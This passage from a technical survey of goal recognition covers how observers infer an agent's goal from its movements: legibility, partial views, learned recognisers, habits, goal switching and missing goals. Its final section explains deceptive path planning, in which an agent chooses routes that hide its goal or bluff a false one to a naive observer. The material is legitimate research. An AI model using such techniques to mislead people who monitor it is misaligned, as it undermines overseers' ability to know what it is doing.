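where m runs over the candidate goals. On the two-goal grid with β = 1, an agent bound for A would receive 0.88 for a first step north, 0.12 for a step south and 0.5 for a step east or west. It gets the same for east as for west because this reward measures how clear a step is and not how much progress it makes. According to Li, people in an online guessing game identified the goal of agents trained this way 85% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that simply behaved optimally. Their average time to answer fell from 18.22 to 15.67 seconds. So the method halved the errors, but it sped people up by only about 14%.

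Legible movement can be worth a longer route when somebody else has to act on a guess about the goal. In a small example from Liu, Pan and colleagues, a leader and a follower must meet at one of several exits, and only the leader knows which. If the leader takes its shortest route, the follower cannot tell whether the goal is exit B or C for the first five steps, so it falls behind, and the two take 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across, and the total is 16. Their training method keeps the ordinary reward and adds a bonus when an action brings the follower's estimated belief closer to the true goal. Li reports that in a maze task of this kind, the method led to correct goal inferences 98% of the time.

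Faria and colleagues tested the same idea with teams that gather food on grids from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20 squares. The leader knew the order in which to collect six items, and the follower had to infer the next one from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. The researchers ran 250 simulations per grid size with each kind of leader, using the same starting positions and the same order of items for both. Teams with a legible leader took about as many steps as teams with an optimal leader, or fewer. The follower was a program that used Bayes' rule, so this experiment is weak evidence about human teammates.

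Another approach adjusts the policy after training. Persiani and Hellström (2023), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add α log P(true policy | state, action) to the agent's Q-value for each action. P is the probability that an assumed observer would assign to the true policy after seeing only that action, and α sets the weight given to clarity. On the two-goal grid with α = 1 and β = 1, the first-step values change from −9 for both north and east to −9.13 for north and −9.69 for east. Even a small α would break the tie in favour of north.

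Persiani and Hellström tried this on an agent moving through tunnels with obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. Each of four policies earned reward from a different colour. The table shows their results as α increases.

| α | Observer's average probability for the true policy | Share of the available reward collected | Tunnels completed without a collision |
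|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

A random guess among the four candidates would be right a quarter of the time, so a single action of the original agent revealed very little. Most of the gain in clarity came by α = 1. Beyond that, the agent hit more obstacles and its goal became only slightly clearer. The agent made its goal clearer mainly by avoiding the other colours, although there was no penalty for crossing them.

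No people took part in these tests. The observer was a program with the same Q-values as the agent, so the results measure how well the agent can make its intention clear to an observer that already has a perfect model of every candidate policy. One advantage of the method is that it needs no destination. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) explains that it works for any set of policies, including ones that collect reward over whole regions and never arrive anywhere. In that case, the observer learns which policy the agent is following, which the paper equates with the agent's intention.

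### An observer who sees only part of the scene

Suppose the observer no longer sees every step, because the camera covers only the columns from x = 4 eastwards. An agent that goes north three times and then east comes into view at (4,3), on its seventh step. One that goes east along the middle row comes into view on its fourth step, but its path doesn't reveal its goal until it turns, also on its seventh step. With this camera, the clearest route on the grid takes as many steps to reveal the goal as the least clear one.

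*Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extends worst-case distinctiveness to this situation. It counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its trajectory reveals the goal, and looks for places to put sensors instead of barriers. A cooperative agent can also help by choosing where to be seen. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), one map is mostly hidden corridors, and the observer can see only three cells. An agent that wants the observer to follow its progress does best to pass through one of these cells early, which reduces the observer's uncertainty about its route.

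The observer may also see the agent clearly but not know which object is at each location. Suppose the agent wants either a charging pad or a water tap. One is at (6,3) and the other is at (6,-3), but the observer doesn't know which is where. After a step north, the probability that the agent is going to (6,3) rises to 0.88, but the probability that it wants the charging pad is still 0.5.

Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, studied this kind of gap with a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated field. The field always contained two apples and two pears in random places. One policy had learned to reach apples and another to reach pears. The observer had a fixed view of only the middle of the field. They then built the PublicSelf model, which the agent uses to estimate what such an observer would conclude about it. The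 model has to allow for the difference between what the agent and the observer see. If the agent moves towards an apple outside the observer's view, the model should not expect the observer to know about the apple.

They compared the model's estimates with the judgements of 11 students, who watched six episodes frame by frame and moved a slider to show how likely each intention was. The results depended on the type of episode:

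- In the simple episodes, the agent soon saw its target and went straight to it. The model's estimates and the students' judgements agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90.
- In the blind episodes, the agent headed for something outside the observer's view. The model kept the two intentions at even odds throughout.
- In the misleading episodes, the agent first moved towards one kind of fruit and then turned away. The correlation was 0.46.

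Not everyone chose even odds in the blind episodes. In one episode, three students began to favour pears when the agent moved right. One explained that an apple was already visible in the middle, so the hidden part of the field was more likely to hold a pear. The reasoning was sensible, but the agent was using the apple policy and heading for a second apple. The middle apple had never been in the agent's view, so the model could not have accounted for the students' argument.

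In the misleading episodes, some students changed their view of what the agent knew, deciding that it had not noticed a pear or had lost sight of it. The model made no such revision. The agent also more often stood still or turned one way and then the other, and some students said they found it hard to choose between the two intentions. Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that these students may have doubted whether the agent had either one.

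These correlations come from nine people because Fukuchi and colleagues excluded two of the 11 participants. Before the agent moved, those two already thought it was more likely to want an apple if it started in front of one, although the instructions said that the starting positions had nothing to do with its intention.

### An unknown arrival time

On the grid every step has the same length, so the agent's speed carries no information. In continuous motion an observer can also use speed, but doesn't know how much time the agent has. An agent that moves slowly may have a nearby goal, or a distant goal and plenty of time.

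In *Goal Inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters*, Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) have the observer estimate three quantities together as the agent's intent: the centre of the goal region, its radius and the time by which the agent intends to arrive. They note that different combinations often produce overlapping trajectories at first. Their observer assumes that the agent's velocity is a rate λ multiplied by the remaining distance to the goal, plus some disturbance. An agent with more time or a larger goal region can use a lower rate.

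Agents with different goals can move almost identically at first. For example, one agent is 10 metres from its goal and has λ = 0.1 per second. Another sets off from the same point in the same direction, towards a goal 20 metres away, with λ = 0.05 per second. Both start at 1 metre per second. Without disturbances, they are only about 2 centimetres apart after one second and 49 centimetres apart after five. An observer whose measurements are off by 10 centimetres could hardly distinguish the two goals in the first second, although it would already know the direction.

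Wang and colleagues handle this with a particle filter, which keeps a large set of weighted guesses. Each of the 1,200 guesses, called particles, combines a place, a radius and an arrival time. For each particle, the program predicts how the agent would move and compares the prediction with the noisy observations. Particles whose predictions fit the observations well gain weight. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies them, discards the rest and scatters some new guesses across the area in case it has missed the right one.

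They ran 100 simulated trials in which the goal was at least 10 metres from the start and the agent had at least 20 seconds to reach it. The observer took 3.28 seconds on average to locate the intent (standard deviation 2.28 seconds). They counted the intent as located once the measured gap between the estimate and the true intent fell below a threshold and stayed there. By the end of a run, the average error was about 0.23 metres in the goal's position and 0.73 seconds in the arrival time.

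This is at most about a sixth of the time the agent had, but it is less early in terms of distance, because an agent that follows this rule moves fastest at the start. With λ = 0.1, it has covered 28% of the way after 3.28 seconds. The simulated agents also moved by the same rule that the observer assumed, so the observer had to work out only where they were going and when.

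## What happens when the agent does not move as the observer expects?

An observer's Q-values describe an agent that heads for its goal efficiently, apart from occasional mistakes. Many agents move differently. They may favour one of two equally short routes, plan badly and double back, switch goals halfway, or still be learning. Some deviate to deceive, which the next section covers. How much these deviations harm the estimate of the goal depends partly on how the observer learned what pursuing each goal looks like.

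### Training a stand-in for each goal

On the two-goal grid, an observer can find the Q-values by counting steps. Where counting is impractical, the observer can train a stand-in agent for each candidate goal. Amado and colleagues did this with a program called GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning). Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The stand-in moves at random at first and later mostly takes the action with the highest entry. After each step, the program shifts the entry for that step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state.

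Each stand-in trained for 500 runs, whether or not its table had converged. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 runs instead changed the length of the routes by only about 5%, and sometimes made them longer.

With a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a discount of 0.9, a first step north on the two-goal grid has a Q-value of 43.0 if the goal is A and 34.9 if it is B. GRAQL can compare such values with the observed steps in three ways.

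**MaxUtil** adds up the Q-values of the observed steps and picks the goal with the highest total, which here is A. It favours nearby goals because it uses the Q-values themselves rather than how far each falls below the best available Q-value. If (2,0) were also a candidate goal, the step north would score 72.9 for it, even though that step leads away from it. Amado and colleagues chose candidate goals that were close to one another, which limits this problem.

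**KL-divergence** is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. GRAQL uses it to compare each goal's policy with an imaginary one that always takes the observed steps. It derives each goal's policy from its table by dividing every Q-value by the sum of the Q-values in that state. The paper calls this a softmax, but it has no exponential and no β, and the resulting policy is close to random. The step north gets a probability of 0.276 for A and 0.224 for B. Using these as likelihoods would give A a posterior of 0.55, whereas the exponential formula with β = 1 gives 0.9997 from the same Q-values. In the printed formula for the comparison, each step contributes p log p, where p is the policy's probability for that step, and the lowest total wins. A wins with −0.355 to B's −0.335. However, p log p is lowest when p is about 0.37 and rises back to 0 when p is 1,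 so a policy that was certain to take the observed step would score no better than one that never took it. This causes no problem on the two-goal grid, where exact Q-values never give a step a probability above 0.3.

The **divergence point** measure finds the first observed step with a probability of 0.1 or less under each goal's policy, and ranks the goal with the latest such step highest. With exact Q-values on the two-goal grid, the least likely step has a probability of about 0.22, so this measure never distinguishes A from B.

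Amado and colleagues tested the three measures on 210 problems. They took ten problems from each of three domains (stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and grid navigation), each with four candidate goals, and made seven versions of each problem. Five versions showed between 10% and 100% of an optimal trajectory. The other two added noise by having the agent take two bad steps that it then had to make up for. For comparison, they ran Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method on the same problems.

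The table shows average F-scores, where 1 is perfect. A recogniser may return several goals if they tie, so the F-score combines precision, the share of the returned goals that are correct, and recall, the share of the true goals that it returns.

| Domain | MaxUtil | KL-divergence | Divergence point | Ramírez and Geffner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
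| Grid | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Blocks, with noise | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi, with noise | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Grid, with noise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

GRAQL did better than the planner-based method on blocks and Hanoi, except that its KL-divergence measure did worse on blocks with noise. In grid navigation, the planner-based method beat two of GRAQL's three measures without noise and all three with noise. The planner-based method rarely missed the true goal there, but it often named other goals too. With 10% of the trajectory visible, it always included the true goal and named more than two goals per problem on average.

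These scores cannot be compared with the previous section's limits on early recognition, because Amado and colleagues hid steps at random instead of cutting off the end of the trajectory. Their grid trajectories averaged 12.4 steps, so an observer shown 10% of one saw about one step, which could come from anywhere, including right beside the goal. The observer also needs to know where a step happened. A version of MaxUtil that was given the actions without the states had a precision of 0.23 on the grid, about the same as guessing at random among four goals, because a step east is a good step from about half the squares, whatever the goal.

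A table cannot cover a robot arm whose joints can take any angle, so DRACO, a program by Nageris and colleagues, uses neural networks instead. The researchers also introduced two new ways to compare observations with a policy. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The Z-score measures how many standard deviations an observation lies from what the policy would typically do. They report that DRACO outperformed earlier recognisers in discrete environments, and by a much wider margin in continuous ones.

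Both programs need the list of goals before training starts. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) consider lists that change. For example, an observer may first ask which town a conference visitor is going to, then which attraction in that town, then which exhibit in the museum. Their program, GATLing, trains Q-functions for a few base goals and blends them when a new goal appears, giving more weight to base goals that lie in a similar direction. Suppose goal C, at (6,0), is added to the two-goal grid. From the starting position, A and B are equally close in direction to C, so the program averages their Q-values. This gives 43.0 for east, 39.0 for north or south, and 34.9 for west, so the blend correctly favours east. GATLing took 1.56 seconds to add a goal, while GRAQL took 485 seconds to learn one. On an empty 8-by-8 grid, GATLing's average F-score was 0.95 and GRAQL's was 0.98.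 Shamir and colleagues expect the blending to fail where Q-values change sharply between neighbouring states.

Other recognisers avoid training a separate policy for each new goal. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, use one policy that takes the goal as an input. *GRAML* (2025) describes a network that learns to place trajectories to the same goal close together and trajectories to different goals further apart. To add a goal, the observer supplies an example trajectory, and the program later picks the goal whose example lies closest to the observed trajectory.

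### A habit that the Q-values miss

If two steps are equally good, an accurate Q-function gives them the same value, but a trained policy may still take the same one every time.

Elhadad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east, much like the two-goal grid. The trip to the store takes equally long whether the person goes north or east first, but this person always goes north first, through a park. One day the person sets off east. An observer who has only the Q-values finds the two destinations equally likely, while one who knows the person's usual route through the park concludes that the person is going to work.

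Suppose an agent steps north first on 95% of its runs to A and east first on 95% of its runs to B. After a step east, the posterior for B should be 0.95. The Q-difference of that step is 0 for both goals, so the standard formula leaves the posterior at 0.5 for any β.

Elhadad and colleagues' program, GRAIL, learns one policy per goal from demonstrations, which are recorded runs with the goal attached. They tried three ways of learning it:

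- Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy together with a second network, which tries to distinguish the policy's runs from the demonstrations. The policy improves by making them harder to distinguish.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly but also learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrations.

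To recognise a goal, GRAIL averages the squared difference between each policy's predicted action and the observed one over the observed steps, then picks the goal with the smallest average. A step east is represented as 1 for east and 0 for the other directions. For the agent above, the policy for A predicts 0.95 for north and 0.05 for east, so its squared difference is about 1.8. The policy for B predicts 0.95 for east and 0.05 for south, so its squared difference is 0.005, and GRAIL picks B. These scores rank the goals but are not probabilities.

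The test used a 9-by-9 grid with one goal in the north-east and one in the south-east. The simulated agent always went north and then east to the first goal, and east and then south to the second. After seeing between 20% and 40% of a run, all three versions of GRAIL had an F-score of 1.0. GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5, no better than chance.

The two habits differ from the first move, which makes the perfect score less surprising. A habit helps an observer infer the goal only if it depends on the goal. If the agent went east first to both goals, GRAIL could not distinguish them until the agent turned.

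GRAQL's score is harder to explain. An observer with exact Q-values should recognise the runs that start north, since north is a mistake for the south-eastern goal. If it then guessed at random on the runs that start east, it would be right three-quarters of the time overall. Elhadad and colleagues attribute the failure to equal Q-values on the stretch shared by routes to both goals, but that accounts for only half the runs, unless GRAQL broke every tie the wrong way. Their record of the training suggests another possible cause. GRAQL's stand-ins had mostly practised going east first to both goals, a habit the agent did not share, so their Q-values for the northern route may have been poor.

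### What the demonstrations are worth

Elhadad and colleagues also compared the programs on agents without this kind of habit. The optimal agents took shortest routes, and the suboptimal ones took the same routes but turned needlessly on the spot before each action. The table shows F1 scores after the observer has seen 10%, 20% and 30% of a run, including only the best of the three imitation methods in each case.

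| Candidate goals | Behaviour | GRAQL | Best GRAIL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Optimal | 0.80, 0.93, 1.00 | 0.73, 0.92, 0.96 |
| 4 | Optimal | 0.72, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.64, 0.89, 0.95 |
| 6 | Optimal | 0.51, 0.81, 0.87 | 0.58, 0.85, 0.92 |
| 2 | Suboptimal | 0.83, 0.90, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 |
| 4 | Suboptimal | 0.46, 0.68, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.75, 1.00 |
| 6 | Suboptimal | 0.31, 0.51, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.71, 0.84 |

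When the agent behaved optimally and there were two or four possible goals, GRAQL scored slightly higher than GRAIL. The needless turns hurt GRAQL badly when there were more goals. With six goals and 30% of the run visible, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.57, while the best GRAIL score fell from 0.92 to 0.84.

Choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results makes GRAIL look better than it would in practice, because an observer would have to pick one in advance. Behavioural cloning was the best of the three in six of the nine suboptimal settings but scored below GRAQL in all nine optimal ones. Each score is an average over only ten tasks, and GRAQL's results varied between tasks, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.26 for six goals. A lead of 0.05, as in the optimal case with six goals and 30% visible, could easily be due to chance. The lead of 0.27 in the suboptimal case is more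 convincing.

In a simulated robot-arm task with four goals and only 2% of the run visible, behavioural cloning also beat DRACO at every noise level Elhadad and colleagues tried. They found that behavioural cloning did better with squared differences as the comparison measure when the demonstrations were noisy, whereas GAIL did better with the Wasserstein distance that DRACO uses.

Behavioural cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal on the grid, compared with 300 for GRAQL, and needed only seven demonstrations per goal. But those demonstrations have to come from an agent that behaves like the observed one, and each has to be labelled with the agent's goal. Elhadad and colleagues designed the habits and needless turns themselves, so the demonstrations and test runs shared the same quirks. They did not test what happens if the agent's habits or the rules of the environment change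 afterwards.

Some such information is necessary in theory. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone generally cannot reveal both what an agent wants and how it turns its wants into actions. For example, on the two-goal grid, an agent that wants A and prefers good steps tends to go north, and so does an agent that wants B and prefers bad steps. An observer who set β to −1, which describes the second kind of agent, would give B a probability of 0.88 after one step north. Nobody would assume that a trained agent prefers bad steps, but its movements alone don't rule it out.

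Smaller errors in the assumed behaviour can matter too. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The softmax model tolerates some errors, since it still leads to the right optimal policies in the long run if the agent takes optimal actions more often than any others. Hong and colleagues showed that, in environments with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the behaviour model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

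Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known, so they do not need to model the behaviour itself. They prove that with enough data this does as well as any method could, even if the behaviour is far from optimal. But the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use, which is essentially the condition that GRAIL depends on. An observer may be able to meet this condition by setting the agent tasks and recording what it does, but not when encountering the agent for the first time.

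### Agents that plan badly

If an agent explores a dead end and turns back, the softmax model treats each wrong step as a separate mistake. On the two-goal grid with β = 1, three steps south multiply the weight for A by exp(−6), or about 0.0025. But an agent whose goal is A may have made only one mistake, such as choosing a bad plan that it then followed for three steps.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, move the randomness from the steps to the planning. Their simulated agent works like this:

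1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will consider before it acts. With their usual settings, the average is about 38.
2. It searches for a route, looking more often at states that seem to lie on a cheap path to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, it takes the partial plan it has reached and follows it.
4. When the plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it plans again from where it is.

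The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, reverses this process to infer the agent's goal from its movements. Like the particle filter in the previous section, it keeps a set of weighted guesses, but each guess combines a goal with a partial plan. It extends a guess only when the agent reaches the end of the guessed plan or departs from it, so the observer doesn't need to solve the whole environment for every goal in advance.

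One test environment is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one run, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which lies behind two doors, but it sets off with only one key and has to go back for another. The algorithm at first rates the yellow gem most likely, then switches to the blue one when the agent turns back. A comparison method with softmax action noise continues to rate the yellow gem most likely, because it treats undoing earlier steps as fairly ordinary noise. In another run, the agent uses its first key on a door on the way to the blue gem before collecting two other keys that it needs. It can then no longer reach the gem, but the algorithm still identifies it as the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's method cannot account for such a failure, because it assumes that the goal is always achievable.

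Eight people judged the goals in ten runs, six of them suboptimal or failed. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the softmax method. This was a pilot study, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A high correlation with human judgements also doesn't show that the algorithm inferred the correct goals.

The results on accuracy are more mixed. After three-quarters of a run in the maze, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases. The softmax method did so in 33%, no better than chance with three goals, mainly because its Q-values had not settled after 250,000 updates. A version of the softmax method that concentrated its computing on the states in the test runs, which no real observer would know in advance, reached 80%. After a quarter of the run, however, that version reached only 44%, compared with 74% for the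 planning model. The planning model's main advantages therefore seem to be earlier recognition and much less computing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their model on runs by agents that did not fit its assumptions. In the maze, again after three-quarters of the run, accuracy was 80% for optimal agents and 79% for five human players, but only 58% for reinforcement-learning agents with softmax noise. Those agents follow a policy computed beforehand instead of planning as they go. Modelling an agent as a limited planner therefore does not necessarily improve goal inference if the agent learned by trial and error.

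### Agents that switch goals

Suppose the agent on the two-goal grid sets out for A, goes north three times, and then switches to B. If it turns straight back south, the posterior for A falls from 0.998 to 0.98, then 0.88, then 0.5, and B becomes the more likely goal only after a fourth step south. If the agent goes east first, which is an equally short route to B, the posterior for A stays at 0.998 for six more steps, until the agent reaches A, and starts to fall only when the agent leaves A.

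*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that assumes the agent can switch between a small number of intentions, each with its own reward function. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, gives each intention a weight at every step. PRISM multiplies each weight by the probability that an agent with that intention would take the observed action, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

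For example, if the network gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8, a step north on the grid raises the probability that the agent is currently pursuing A to 0.65. With equal weights, it would be 0.88. Earlier steps affect this probability only through the network's weights, so three early steps north need not lower B's probability for the rest of the run. To learn the weights and the reward functions, PRISM alternates between estimating which intention explains each step and updating them to fit that estimate.

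In a test with known answers, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid headed for one corner but could give up and return to the opposite corner after running into barriers. The chance of giving up was 15% after one barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. PRISM predicted held-out runs better than four other methods, and its estimate of the intention changed sharply after repeated barriers. A method whose switching model had no memory came close. Averaged over the states, PRISM's error in the value of the recovered behaviour was lower than that method's for both intentions. A method with a single reward function had a lower error than either while the agent was heading for its goal (2.06, compared with 2.40 for PRISM), but a higher error than PRISM on the return journey (6.74, compared with 5.60).

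Sheng and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth, where a mouse could get water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM recovered one reward function that led to the water, one that led to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which they called exploring. Its log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method that also allowed for history. If these are averages per step, PRISM assigned the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for the earlier method. The gain in prediction is modest, but the switches between intentions also coincided with visits to the water and the entrance.

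For human-operated robot arms, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The fit improved steadily from two intentions to six without levelling off, so the number of intentions was a matter of judgement. Sheng and colleagues showed the results for four because more produced very short segments that were hard to name. The method therefore doesn't clearly show how many goals an agent has. It also works on complete recordings, so it cannot yet detect a switch between goals while the agent is still moving.

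### Agents that are still learning

Early in training, an agent may move almost at random. An untrained agent on the grid steps north a quarter of the time, whatever its designers reward. After a step north, an observer with β = 1 would give A a probability of 0.88. An observer with β close to 0 would keep the probability close to 0.5, which is more sensible.

People seem to make a similar allowance. In the second study in *Can you see how I learn?*, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One cleaned a room without breaking furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. The participants gave 816 written answers about what the robots wanted, what they knew, and how they made decisions and learned. Many answers about the early stage mentioned a lack of knowledge or a goal of learning about the surroundings, but almost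 none did by the last stage. Participants' ratings of how much each robot had learned also rose over time, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first.

An observer may explain odd movements by thinking "it doesn't know the way yet", an explanation that the list of goals does not include. But participants also described goals that the agent was not rewarded for. One thought that the cleaning robot wanted to "map the area out in more detail", although its reward came from cleaning and reaching the exit. In an earlier interview study with nine people, an observer thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but the reward did not include safety. An agent that avoids obstacles because hitting them ends the run early can look cautious. The researchers suggest that people project their own understanding of a task onto the agent. The briefing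 may have encouraged this by asking participants to imagine that they were the agent's teachers.

### A goal that is missing from the list

All the recognisers above can also go wrong when the agent's goal is not on the observer's list, even if the agent moves efficiently and has no odd habits. Suppose the agent on the two-goal grid is going to (0,3), three squares north of the start, and the observer's list contains only A and B. With β = 1, the posterior for A rises to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998 as the agent makes its three moves north, exactly as it would if the agent were going to A.

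Each step is optimal for A, so the Q-differences for A add up to 0, and the observer can't detect the error by checking how well the best candidate fits. The same can happen with any missing goal in the rectangle between the start and A. Apart from A, this rectangle has 20 squares above the middle row, and an agent heading for any of them can reach it without taking a step that counts against A.

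A missing goal in the west is easier to notice. If the agent goes west three times, the posterior stays at 0.5, but the Q-differences for A and B both add up to 6. Under the full softmax policy, an agent bound for either goal would do this only about twice in 10,000 runs. An observer who looked only at the posterior would miss that both goals fit badly, because dividing by the sum removes any sign of it.

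The observer can add "somewhere else" to the list of goals, but such a vague option can become probable only when the named goals fit the agent's steps badly. Suppose the observer gives this option a prior of 0.1, splits the rest equally between A and B, and assumes that an agent going somewhere else takes each of the four steps equally often. After three steps west, the probability of "somewhere else" rises to 0.89. After three steps north, it falls to 0.04 because A fits those steps perfectly, even though the agent is going somewhere else.

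Adding (0,3) to the list would help, and GATLing or GRAML could add it quickly, but only once somebody has thought of that goal. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL also depends on a complete list and that discovering unlisted goals would require additional tools. Demonstrations of the agent's habits could make the error worse, because if the agent usually goes north first on its way to A, three steps north match A even better.

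The agent then stops at (0,3). A person would probably take this as a sign that it had arrived. If standing still doesn't count as an action, it has no effect in the formula. If it does count, with the same penalty of 1 as a step, its Q-difference is 1 for both A and B, which cancels out. Either way, the posterior for A stays at 0.998 however long the agent stands there.

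## What does misleading movement do to the estimate, and what does it cost the agent?

An agent can also spoil the estimate on purpose. Even if its goal is on the observer's list and the observer has the right map, costs and β, the agent can choose its route based on how the observer will interpret it. Most research on this uses a naive observer, which assumes that the agent is not trying to mislead it.

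### Hiding and bluffing

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into hiding the truth (dissimulation) and showing something false (simulation). A moving agent hides its goal by keeping several goals plausible, and bluffs by making a false goal look more likely than the true one. Some later papers, including the one by Suttle and colleagues, call these ambiguity and exaggeration.

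*Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) defines bluffing and hiding in terms of the observer's posterior over goals. A step is truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise, even if there is a tie. The agent is bluffing when a false goal is more probable than the true one, and the size of the bluff is the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the true goal. Masters and Sardina measure hiding with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With two candidate goals, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain.

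On the two-goal grid, an agent heading for A can take all its east steps first, which hides its goal for six steps without making its path longer.

To bluff, the agent could go six steps east, two south and five north, which takes 13 steps instead of 9. With β = 1, the posterior for A falls to 0.12 at (6,-1) and 0.018 at (6,-2). It rises as the agent returns north, reaching 0.5 at (6,0) and 0.88 one step later. Entropy measures only how sure the observer is, so it is 0.13 bits both at (6,-2), where the observer favors the wrong goal, and at (6,2), where the observer gives A a probability of 0.98.

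The order of the steps matters here too. In the table, B's average lead is B's probability minus A's, averaged over the steps of the walk. A negative value means A was ahead on average.

| Walk to A | Steps | Lowest posterior for A | Steps with B ahead | B's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 north, 6 east | 9 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 6 east, 3 north | 9 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 6 east, 2 south, 5 north | 13 | 0.018 | 3 | −0.02 |
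| 1 south, 6 east, 4 north | 11 | 0.12 | 7 | 0.24 |
| 2 south, 6 east, 5 north | 13 | 0.018 | 9 | 0.43 |

If the agent goes south at the start instead of at the end, the walk still takes 13 steps, but B stays ahead for nine of them instead of three. Even a single step south, which adds two steps to the walk, keeps B at 0.88 for seven steps.

A bluff works best against an observer who expects efficient movement. At (6,-2), the posterior for A is 0.40 with β = 0.1, 0.018 with β = 1, and about 0.000006 with β = 3. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022) point out in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that if the observer expects no efficiency at all, every goal stays equally likely whatever the agent does, so nobody can mislead this observer. Their deceptive agent then takes a shortest route. A high β lets an observer reach the right answer sooner when the agent is honest, but it also makes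 the observer more confident in the wrong answer when the agent bluffs.

Misleading movement affects the estimate only if the observer sees it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* gives an example in which the observer is almost 100% confident halfway through the run that the decoy is the goal, and begins to predict the correct goal only at about step 30. In another example, the observer sees only part of the area. One agent passes through that part and misleads the observer, while another avoids it and gives the observer no information. The paper describes the second agent as more successful.

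### The last deceptive point

Every path to the true goal has a last point at which that goal is not the single most probable one. Masters and Sardina call this the last deceptive point. After it, the observer's estimate stays correct. If the agent goes six steps east and then three north, the last deceptive point is (6,0). If it goes six east, two south and five north, the point is still (6,0), reached for the second time on the way back north.

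The agent reaches its last deceptive point after six steps when it hides and after ten when it bluffs, but in both cases it is then three steps from A. The bluff makes the observer confidently wrong for a while and delays the discovery by four steps. A guard who needs four steps to close off A, and who waits to be sure, is too late either way. The bluff helps the agent only if the guard acts on the false estimate, for example by going to B.

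Masters and Sardina distinguish deceiving for longer from deceiving further along the way. They measure the second by path completion:

path completion = cost of the best route from the start − cost of the best route from the current point

At (6,0), the value is 9 − 3 = 6 for both walks. If the score had counted steps instead, an agent could have improved it by circling a decoy indefinitely.

No walk on this grid can do better than 6, because A is ahead on every square within the three-step radius calculated earlier, whatever route the agent took.

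But the starting square can change this limit. If the agent starts at (0,2), it is seven steps from A and eleven from B. An observer who corrects for the start, as in the standard formula, keeps even odds as the agent goes east along that row, because each step brings it equally closer to both goals. The odds are still even when the agent reaches (6,2), one step from A. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), agents hide their goal by approaching the line of points equally far from the true and false goals, then turning towards the true one. On the two-goal grid, this line is the middle row. Going there keeps the odds even for an agent that starts at (0,0), but would make B seem more likely for one that starts at (0,2).

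Masters and Sardina compared ways of choosing a route in 50 problems on maps from video games, with three extra candidate goals placed at random. They checked whether each route was deceptive at several points before it came within the true goal's radius. The table shows the percentage that were deceptive halfway to the radius and 99% of the way there.

| Route | Average cost | Halfway | At 99% |
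|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To a false goal first, then to the true one | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest route through a point at the edge of the radius | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but avoiding every truthful step on the way | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

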